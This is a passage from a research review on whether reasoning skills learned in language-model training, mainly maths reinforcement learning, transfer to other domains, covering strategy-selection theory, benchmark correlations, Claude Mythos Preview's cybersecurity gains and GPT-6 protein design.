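The results may also depend on the model family. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which other families responded less to random rewards than Qwen did. Pang and colleagues found that their method for Qwen gave Llama almost no benefit until they started from a version that already followed instructions and moved from medium to hard maths problems. A Berkeley study from October 2026 found transfer in opposite directions in two models. These experiments also provide little evidence about long projects, because most of the tests require only a single answer. The database task is more like an agent's work because it allows a few rounds of queries before the final answer, but Yin and colleagues left long agent tasks to future work.

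Whether training creates an ability or brings it out matters less to someone trying to confine a model to one domain. A company that wants a maths assistant that is bad at programming can't rely on leaving code out of reinforcement learning, because maths practice may improve its programming anyway. Leaving out logic puzzles might work better for limiting a model's skill at them, at least in models of this size. But the results of Pang and colleagues suggest that a lot of maths practice could help an assistant learn logic puzzles faster once someone started training it on them.

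## What is carried over when transfer happens?

Maths practice can make one language model better at planning and another one worse, even when both practise on the same problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 maths problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had used. (This Berkeley team is separate from the one behind GURU.) Of 14 tests outside maths, scores rose in both models on two and fell in both on four. On the other eight, the models moved in opposite directions. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

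| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (standard maths) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (contest programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling outside tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

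Google had already trained this version of Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model. Gemma also gained little at maths, and a few of the eight opposite changes include a move of less than one point.

The same model can respond differently to very similar training. Huan and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base improved on every test, but here it got worse at following instructions and at spotting invented facts. On the planning test, it started far higher than in their experiment but ended at almost the same score, so most of the gain they measured probably did come from learning to give a usable answer.

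Some of the losses come from behaviors learned in training. In one ToolUse problem, the task is to get five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen wrote the one correct tool request and stopped. After training, it wrote the same request but then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so it failed.

### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

To see how Qwen's reasoning had changed, the Berkeley researchers gave it 240 maths, science and programming questions and collected 16 answers to each, both before and after the maths training. Another language model described the strategy in each answer, then grouped the answers by strategy, without knowing which version of Qwen had written them.

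The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. It fell most in programming, although the training contained only maths. One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a certain distance apart in a list. Before training, eight of the 16 answers used binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Six compared the pairs one by one, and two sorted the numbers' positions by value. After training, all 16 used binary search.

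Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Training may not have created these strategies, because 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from all 16.

The researchers took far larger samples on BoxNet, a set of puzzles about moving coloured boxes to their targets. Qwen's Pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Its Pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0%, so after practising maths it could solve at least 17 puzzles, out of 100, that it had previously failed on all 1,024 attempts.

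Even that doesn't prove that Qwen had learned a new strategy. If a model solves a puzzle with probability r on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^N

Raising a model's success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 0.3% raises its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 1,024 attempts from 64% to 95%. A small increase in how often a model uses a rare strategy can therefore look like a new ability. In the most extreme example, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts at one puzzle to 749. The initial result is compatible with a success rate of about 0.29%, so training may have made a very rare kind of plan about 250 times as common, or it may have produced a new kind. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that it is usually hard to tell whether a new behaviour was absent from the base model or only improbable.

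Training can also make a model lose a useful strategy. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen on the maths problems plus 5,000 programming problems. One contest problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first, which avoids examining every pair. The trained copy never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. This loss isn't visible in the trained copy's overall Pass@1 on contest problems, which rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

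### How a preference for a strategy spreads

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these results with a simplified mathematical model of reasoning. In it, a language model first chooses a strategy from a fixed collection and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that work on the practice problems more likely, and this preference spreads to other problems that have similar features inside the network. With a single practice problem, the chance of choosing strategy z on a new problem becomes proportional to

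(old chance of z on the new problem) × (new chance of z on the practice problem / old chance of z on the practice problem)^c

Here c measures how much the features of the two problems overlap. It is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if the network represents them identically. Suppose two strategies start out equally likely on both problems, and training makes one of them four times as likely as the other on the practice problem. If c is 1, that strategy also becomes four times as likely as the other on the new problem. If c is 0.5, it becomes twice as likely (√4 = 2), and if c is 0, the two stay equally likely. With many practice problems, their effects multiply.

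If training continues for long enough, only the strategies with the most support from similar practice problems remain. Their chances relative to one another stay as they were in the base model. If the model also carries out every strategy perfectly, then

success after training = (original chance of the favoured strategies that work) / (original chance of all favoured strategies)

For example, suppose a base model picks strategies A, B and C on a new task with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only B and C work, so the model succeeds half the time. If training favours A and B equally, the model stops using C and its success rate falls to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If training favours B and C, the success rate rises to 1. If training favours only A, it falls to 0, even though the model could have carried out B or C perfectly.

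The same training can help a model that starts with a different mix of strategies. Suppose another model also uses a strategy D, which never works, and picks A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. It succeeds 40% of the time at first. Training that favours A and B equally raises this to 0.3/0.5, or 60%, because it removes D. Qwen and Gemma may have moved in opposite directions for a similar reason.

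The theory depends on strong assumptions. It assumes a fixed collection of strategies, so it can't show whether training creates new ones. It also assumes that each problem's features stay fixed during training and that the practice problems share no features, although the researchers say a weaker condition is enough. Training is assumed to proceed in tiny steps, with a very small penalty for moving away from the base model. The formula for success also assumes that practice doesn't change how well the model carries out strategies on the new task. Nobody has measured the overlaps between real maths problems and BoxNet puzzles, so the theory can explain a gain or a loss afterwards but can't yet predict which will happen.

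Early results are also an unreliable basis for forecasts. The researchers fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. Maths scores stayed close to the curves, but programming and planning scores were harder to predict.

The theory also suggests why imitation often does more damage than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that solves the practice problems, while imitation strengthens only the ones in the worked examples. When the researchers had both models imitate solutions by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside maths and Qwen on ten. Qwen may have suffered less because its strategies were closer to the larger model's. But both models scored 0 on two of the tests, which probably means they weren't answering in the required format.

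In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested the choice of strategy more directly by giving a small Qwen model arithmetic problems in an invented number system. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model can work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result, and each strategy suits one kind of problem.

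One copy of the model learned only to work forwards, another only backwards, and a third learned both but chose between them at random. All three then trained on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The forward copy levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward copy at about 50%, because neither improved on problems that didn't suit its strategy. The copy with both strategies reached at least 95%, mostly because it learned which one to use on which problem. It also got better at carrying them out. No copy developed a new strategy, but this was a small model trained on one artificial task.

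### Does the network group problems by subject or by method?

How far a preference for a strategy spreads depends on which problems the network represents as similar. If similarity depends on subject matter, training on maths should mostly affect maths. If it depends on method, the effect could reach any subject that uses the same method.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of such methods in the training text. For two Cohere models, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers to 80 questions. The answers to factual questions often appeared among the 500 most influential documents (55% of the time for the smaller model). The answers to simple maths problems appeared there 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The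 documents that most influenced the maths answers tended instead to show how to solve such problems. For example, code for finding the slope of a line influenced the answers to many slope questions with different numbers.

What carries over seems to be a reusable but narrow method. Ruis and colleagues found that training documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to others, but mostly not to questions that needed a different procedure, such as solving an equation. They also found that computer code was unusually influential for all the maths tasks they studied, and asked whether models could learn several kinds of task from it. They could examine only a small sample of the training text, so they may have missed more influential documents.

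Two years later, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) found signs of grouping by method inside the network. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, they had eight models solve 3,800 maths problems. They fed each solution back through the model that wrote it and recorded how active each part of the network was and how much it mattered. A program then grouped the solutions by these recordings, without seeing the topics.

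When the program grouped solutions by the activity inside the models, 37% of the groups had more than 70% of their problems from one topic. When it grouped the same solutions by their wording, 82% did. The activity therefore followed topic much less than the text did. Two other language models judged whether the solutions in each activity-based group shared a specific method. The first found a shared method in 82% of these groups and 6% of random mixtures, and the second in 77% and 11%.

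Goudarzi and colleagues also asked the models to solve the same problem by different methods. Changing the method usually moved the solution to another group, while rewording the problem usually didn't, except in one model. But the groups overlapped considerably, and solutions with similar overall activity may not use the same circuits. All the problems were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model handles a tax question and a chess position the same way when both require working backwards.

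A training experiment by the same group gives stronger evidence that methods carry over. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) paired each of two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), with each of two methods. One method is to find a quantity that stays the same while everything else changes. The other is to count the same collection in two ways and compare the results. The researchers trained copies of five base models to imitate 450 worked solutions from one combination of topic and method, then tested them on the other combinations.

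Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 28.8% of the combinatorics problems that suited the unchanging-quantity method. A copy trained to use this method on probability problems solved 50.8%. A copy trained to use the other method on combinatorics problems solved 22.9%, fewer than the untrained model.

The pattern held in all 40 comparisons, half of which used problems from number theory and geometry and two other methods. Training on the same method in a different topic beat training on the same topic with a different method by an average of 10.8 points in one set of problems and 14.3 in the other. Similar wording can't explain this, because problems on the same topic were worded more alike than problems that shared a method. People may also generalize by method as they gain expertise. Goudarzi and colleagues cite a classic finding that physics experts sort problems by principle, such as conservation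 of energy, while novices sort them by visible features, such as ramps.

### New steps, or better use of old ones?

If methods carry over, reasoning training might teach a model new methods or teach it when to use the ones it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine reasoning models with the base models they came from. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning models' solutions into a few kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. They then had each base model write its own solutions. Where its next token differed from the reasoning model's, they used the reasoning model's internal activity to identify which kind of step was due and pushed the base model's activity toward that kind of step.

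For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, pushing the base model toward chosen kinds of reasoning step on only about 5–12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap between the two models on maths tests. For instance, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 69.5% to 95.5% on school word problems, while its reasoning version scored 97.2%. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random in two of the models, they closed only 20–28% of the gap, so much of what reinforcement learning taught seems to be which kind of step to use and when.

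The same technique closed only about 11% of the gap for models that had learned by imitating worked solutions, including one also trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation may have taught these models steps that their base models lacked. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their technique might just be worse at capturing what imitation teaches.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a few fixed opening tokens can trigger reasoning that a base model is already capable of, without any example or instruction to reason. These cues work because of associations in the training data. By changing the data, the researchers could make an arbitrary token work as a cue or stop an existing cue from working.

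Other experiments are harder to explain as better timing alone. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could not fully solve in 128 attempts at each. After staged reinforcement learning, the model solved every puzzle in the test. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found both effects in models they trained from scratch on chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out good moves the model had almost never chosen, but also strengthened some bad ones.

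A model could also combine old steps into a new strategy. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models playing Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, could assemble familiar operations into patterns missing from their training. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practised two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

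The disagreement may arise partly because the models started with different abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the model can already do. A model that can do all the necessary steps may learn to combine them, but one that lacks a basic step may make no progress. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning fails to add missing basic skills unless it lasts about as long as the original training.

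### Keeping a method within one subject

Leaving a subject out of extra training may not keep a model from improving at it, partly because subjects share methods. A company's assistant that learns from tax practice to split a problem into cases or work backwards from a deadline may well do the same in a marketing campaign. This is an extrapolation, since Goudarzi and colleagues saw methods carry over only between topics within maths, but the BoxNet results suggest that maths practice can also affect which strategies a model chooses in planning. To keep a method out of marketing, the company might have to leave it out of tax training too, which would make the assistant worse at its own job.

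Training can also narrow a model. If training on tax problems rewards careful checking and never rewards brainstorming, the assistant might stop brainstorming even when a marketing campaign needs it. It may still be able to brainstorm but not think to do so, and a tester who saw its poor plans could mistake this for a lack of ability. The tester can check by explicitly asking it to brainstorm, since the models in Goudarzi and colleagues' experiment usually changed their method when asked. Nobody seems to have tried such a prompt on the contest problem that Qwen stopped solving. If reminding Qwen to sort the numbers let it solve the problem again, the failure would be easy to fix.

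A company could not rely on this kind of narrowing, because the same training may narrow one model and broaden another. A limit would probably last longer if the base model had never learned one of the basic steps a subject requires. But such steps are likely to be useful in many subjects, including the one the assistant is built for.

The theory of strategy selection also partly supports Matt MacDermott's view that training can stop a model from considering an option without changing its goals. In the theory, training can eliminate a strategy because it earned no reward on similar practice problems, even if it is the only one that would work on a new problem. However, the theory assumes that a model chooses a strategy only once per answer. A model that reasons at length can switch strategies when one is failing, as Jeremy Gillen expects a capable planner to do.

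## Do leading models gain abilities they were not trained for?

Developers of the leading models publish little about their training, so outsiders usually have to guess whether an unexpected skill carried over from other tasks or came from training on that skill. Researchers who give a small language model extra maths training don't have this problem, because they know exactly what they added.

The clearest dispute is over Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It was far better than the company's earlier models at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" it for this, and attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work for a long time without help). If they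 are right, a company can't keep a model from becoming good at attacking software just by leaving attacks out of its training.

### A jump in computer security

In one test, Anthropic's models tried to write working attacks using flaws that Mozilla had since fixed in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. In a second test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

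Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues point out that it can't have remembered these from its training text. But a model that had practised on thousands of other flaws could also find new ones, so the discoveries don't rule out targeted practice.

Breaking into software is close to ideal for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because there is a vast amount of free software to practise on and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. Carlini and colleagues looked for memory errors partly because these are easy to confirm. A company that already trains models to write and test code also has most of the tools needed for this training. If general improvements had caused the jump, one might expect equally dramatic gains in other subjects, but Anthropic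 singles out security as the area where the model is "strikingly capable".

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued that targeted practice explains much of the progress on benchmarks. In a passage Dwarkesh Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Millidge describes companies spending billions of dollars on experts who write questions and worked examples "targeting these precise capabilities". On this view, such a sharp rise in one area suggests that someone trained the model for it.

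A sharp rise can also have a more ordinary cause. An attack usually takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing an attack with k steps is

p^k

If an attack takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of its attacks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 36%. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore look like a new ability when the test counts only complete attacks.

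Results from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, fit this pattern. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It solved 73% of the institute's expert-level security exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks may be harder to attack.

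The arithmetic shows how a small change could produce a large jump, but that change could itself have come from practising attacks. A more informative test is whether security skill rose faster than the general trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 security benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

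Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI considers the advance there clear. It is less sure of an advance in finding flaws. After the release, twenty-one organisations recorded serious flaws at 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million worth of model use for finding flaws, so people were searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, which left less room for a jump.

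### What would settle the dispute?

Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at security as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. The later training presumably made the difference. It could have included practice at attacks or simply more practice at programming. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing scores for versions saved at many points during training. It would support the company's account if security and ordinary programming scores rose together, but a jump in security alone, soon after Anthropic added a new set of training tasks, would count against it.

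A list of the training tasks would also help, though people might still argue over the word "explicitly". Carlini and colleagues note that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. A company could train a model to repair thousands of security flaws and truthfully say it had never trained the model to attack anything. Whether the resulting skill at attacking counts as transfer would depend on whether repairing and attacking belong to the same domain.

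The strongest evidence would come from comparing two copies of the same model, one trained on everything and the other on everything except tasks related to security. This would be very expensive at the size of Mythos Preview, but outsiders could try it with an open model, which anyone can download, and some of these are now good enough. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, without human input, for about $1,000 each. They don't show where GLM 5.3 got the skill. An experimenter could train a weaker open model only on ordinary programming and measure how much better it becomes at attacks.

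Both explanations may be partly right. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, and Opus 4.6's two successful attacks show that general coding skill was already enough to produce one. Practice could then have made a rare success common, much as maths practice may have done for Gemma on one of the box puzzles. In that case, leaving security out of training would have made the model worse at attacks but still capable of some.

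### A general model that designs proteins

In November 2026 OpenAI described a similar surprise in biology. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task for which researchers usually use specialised AI models. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Designers often want one that will bind to a target protein in the body, as many drugs do.

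GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, and specialised models then supplied the amino acids and helped to choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the proteins and tested them in a laboratory, where 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The number of GPT-6.2's proteins that bound ranged from 18 for one target to one for another.

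The models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked. They rewrote the binding parts of six small antibodies in 182 ways, and 70% of the new versions bound to the target. In a similar test on fragments of five antibody drugs, 66% of 272 redesigned fragments still bound.

oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, also covers the tests that OpenAI ran on computers. One task was to build a protein around a fixed piece of structure. An internal research model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, although GPT-6.2, the model behind the laboratory designs, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93% and a specialised model 50%. The general models were weak at predicting a protein's full shape from its amino acids, and OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation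 may have raised some of the benchmark scores.

For one target, the model first proposed ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support such a fit. One would expect a model with general reasoning skill and knowledge of biology to break a goal into parts and test the options in this way. But "intrinsic" here means that the models didn't use specialised models to generate the shapes. A model that had practised extensively with proteins could meet this description, so OpenAI's results are weaker evidence of transfer than Anthropic's explicit statement about training, if that statement is accurate.

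The experiment with small binding proteins also shows how tools can make up for abilities a model lacks. GPT-6.2 did not take those designs all the way to the laboratory alone; specialised models did the remaining work. An agent with access to such models could use them itself, so a company that tested the agent only without them might overestimate how confined it is.

### What a common factor in test scores means

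If models have a general skill that carries over to new subjects, those that are better at maths should usually be better at programming, science and office work too. Benchmark scores show this pattern. Epoch AI ranked models on a set of benchmarks and compared the rankings. For a typical pair of benchmarks the correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both. For pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding, it was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for pairs within a category.

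A method called *principal component analysis* shows how much of this pattern a single number can capture. Imagine just two benchmarks, with scores x and y rescaled so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance is a measure of how widely scores are spread. If the correlation between x and y is r, two new scores contain all the information in the old ones:

(x + y)/√2, with variance 1 + r

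(x − y)/√2, with variance 1 − r

The sum is high for models that do well on both benchmarks, and the difference is high for models that do better on x than on y. When r is 0.7, the sum has a variance of 1.7 out of a total of 2, so it accounts for 85% of the variation between models, compared with only 50% when r is 0.

With many benchmarks, a computer finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest possible variance. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. Even random numbers produce some of these sums, called components, by chance, so researchers compare the results with those from random data of the same size.

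Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this to real scores. The largest component accounted for about half the variance. It gave similar positive weights to benchmarks of science, programming, maths and several other skills, so a model's score on this component works like a measure of overall ability. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and the analysis filled these gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look somewhat more orderly than they are.

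The next component was much smaller, and only just distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or doing office tasks but relatively poor at understanding video and at very hard maths. The five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large component, and scores would rise together under either one. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers who raise it make their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers do separate work on each.

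Suppose, as an invented example, that skill at contracts and skill at cooking are unrelated, so practice at one never helps the other. Each year companies buy more training data for both, and scores on each rise from 20 to 30 to 40. The two scores will be perfectly correlated across the three years' models, which could wrongly suggest that the skills are linked, when both scores rose because companies bought more data for each.

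The real data have this problem. One benchmark in Epoch AI's collection covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates tends to raise correlations. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would be more informative, but there would be fewer of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) includes time in an analysis of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, treating each model like a person taking a set of intelligence tests. But AI companies compete over benchmark scores, while people don't usually spend years preparing for intelligence tests, so a common factor is even harder to interpret in models than *g* is in people.

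Plenty of evidence shows that developers pay to train separate skills. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments for reinforcement learning. Some make copies of shopping or delivery websites for agents to practise on, often for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is, but notes that developers might spend this way even if skills transferred well.

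In experiments with small models, training on maths improved programming, but improvement on logic puzzles mostly required training on those puzzles, so transfer was only partial. For leading models, Epoch AI suggests testing an unusual task that is absent from their training and checking whether scores rise with overall ability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. People also like to share tests that leading models fail, so the best-known unusual tests may not be typical.

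### Uneven ability

The pattern that Epoch AI called Claudiness was still visible in 2026. The organisation combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also scores individual subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for maths but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The differences between these two very capable models are small. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 later raised the overall record from 169 to 174.

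Differences between tasks can be much larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research work without human help. The estimate from August to mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Both tasks belong to AI development, so an agent's reliability can vary widely within a single domain.

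People may also find it harder to write code that serves a model than to watch a training run for problems, so this comparison doesn't quite measure jaggedness. In another comparison, OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation.

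Progress in maths has been uneven too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) notes that AI systems have solved hundreds of important problems, including a Millennium Prize problem, but have done best where a result is easy to check, which is true of a counterexample but not of a fruitful new theory. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

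Jaggedness fits easily with the contingent world, because companies can buy practice for some skills and neglect others. It is also compatible with a general planner, which would still fail wherever it lacked the relevant facts or rules of thumb. A tester could distinguish the two by giving the model the missing information and seeing whether its performance improves quickly. A good manual might be enough for a model with a general planner, but a model whose planning skill is tied to familiar tasks would also need practice.

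### Patel's argument from what companies buy

In December 2025 Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, took AI companies' spending as a sign that they expected their models to remain bad at generalising and at learning on the job. The companies were paying for environments that taught models to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argued that this training would soon be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they weren't, AI that could do most human work was not close.

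Patel considered the argument that building a skill into a model once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought it ignored how much of a job is specific to one workplace. His example was a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel agreed, but noted that someone would have to train one model for the way her laboratory prepares slides and another for the next small task, while a new employee would pick up both from a few explanations.

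Spending on training for specific skills shows that companies don't expect transfer to do everything, but they may still expect it to do a lot. Suppose a model trained on other tasks completes 70% of spreadsheet jobs, and a few weeks of spreadsheet practice would raise this to 95%. The 70% would be impressive transfer, but a company would still pay for the practice, because a model that fails 30% of jobs is of little use to customers. Spending on a skill reflects the value of the remaining improvement, which can be high even when transfer is strong.

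A commenter on the essay went further and argued that the separate environments might together produce the general skill. Training on varied text gave models common sense about the world, and training on varied tasks might give them common sense about how to act in it. Such an agent could enter an unfamiliar situation, take notes and work out what to do. The commenter also imagined thousands of copies of a model noticing that they lacked a skill, building an environment to practise it and sharing the result. The copies might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn the job sooner. Such a group could learn skills outside its original domain even if no single copy learned well from a few examples.

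Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still did not think models generalise well. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls GPT-6 "narrow intelligence", says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and points out that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't be his video editor. He also still regards quick learning, such as learning an unfamiliar video game, as a key difference between people and AI.

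He dropped an objection to automating AI research. In 2025 some people had told him that companies only needed to build a superhuman AI researcher, which could then discover how to make AI learn as people do. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. He now thinks it can, because AI research resembles the parts of maths where models already excel. Researchers can measure whether a new training method works, and a persistent system that connects ideas from neighbouring fields can find many improvements without a deep new theory.

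One listener objected that most of the work is choosing a good measure and producing data and environments for it. Patel answered that useful measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and that methods that improve scores on them tend to work in many areas. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models began with school maths and simple programming problems and are now useful in many other domains.

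These are mostly examples of general training methods, not of trained models with general reasoning skill. The transformer works for both text and images, but a transformer trained only to translate can't generate a picture. Companies could use one method everywhere and still have to supply separate practice for each subject, as in the contingent world. Patel's new argument depends only on the method being general. If he is right, an AI system could be excellent at AI research and poor at almost everything else, and still help to build a successor that is good at everything.

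## Where does reasoning fail when a task departs from training?

A small change to a familiar task can make a capable language model fail. Such failures are the strongest evidence that a model's skill is limited to tasks like those in its training data, because a general method should still work after a small change. For example, someone who understands addition can soon learn to add in base 9.

Everyday numbers use base 10, so each column is worth ten times the one to its right. In base 9, each column is worth only nine times as much, and the digits go up to 8. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, you first add 7 and 5. That makes twelve, which is one nine and three more, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 is 6, so the answer is 63. In base 10, the answer is 62.

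A model that answers 62 to the base-9 problem may lack knowledge, such as what "base 9" means. It may know what base 9 is but lack the skill to carry reliably at nine. Or it may have both the knowledge and the skill but give the familiar answer anyway. These differences matter for confinement because a short explanation can supply missing knowledge, while missing skill usually takes practice to build, and a model that defaults to the familiar answer may correct it when it checks its work.

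### Changing one familiar rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 kinds of task in this way. For example, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, and made a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4, when told to think step by step, got 98% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but 39% in base 9. Its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 74% in ordinary Python to 25% in the altered version.

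The researchers also checked whether models understood the new rules. GPT-4 could give the next number after a given one in base 9 90% of the time, so not knowing the rules explains only a small part of the drop. Familiarity seems to explain more, since GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer.

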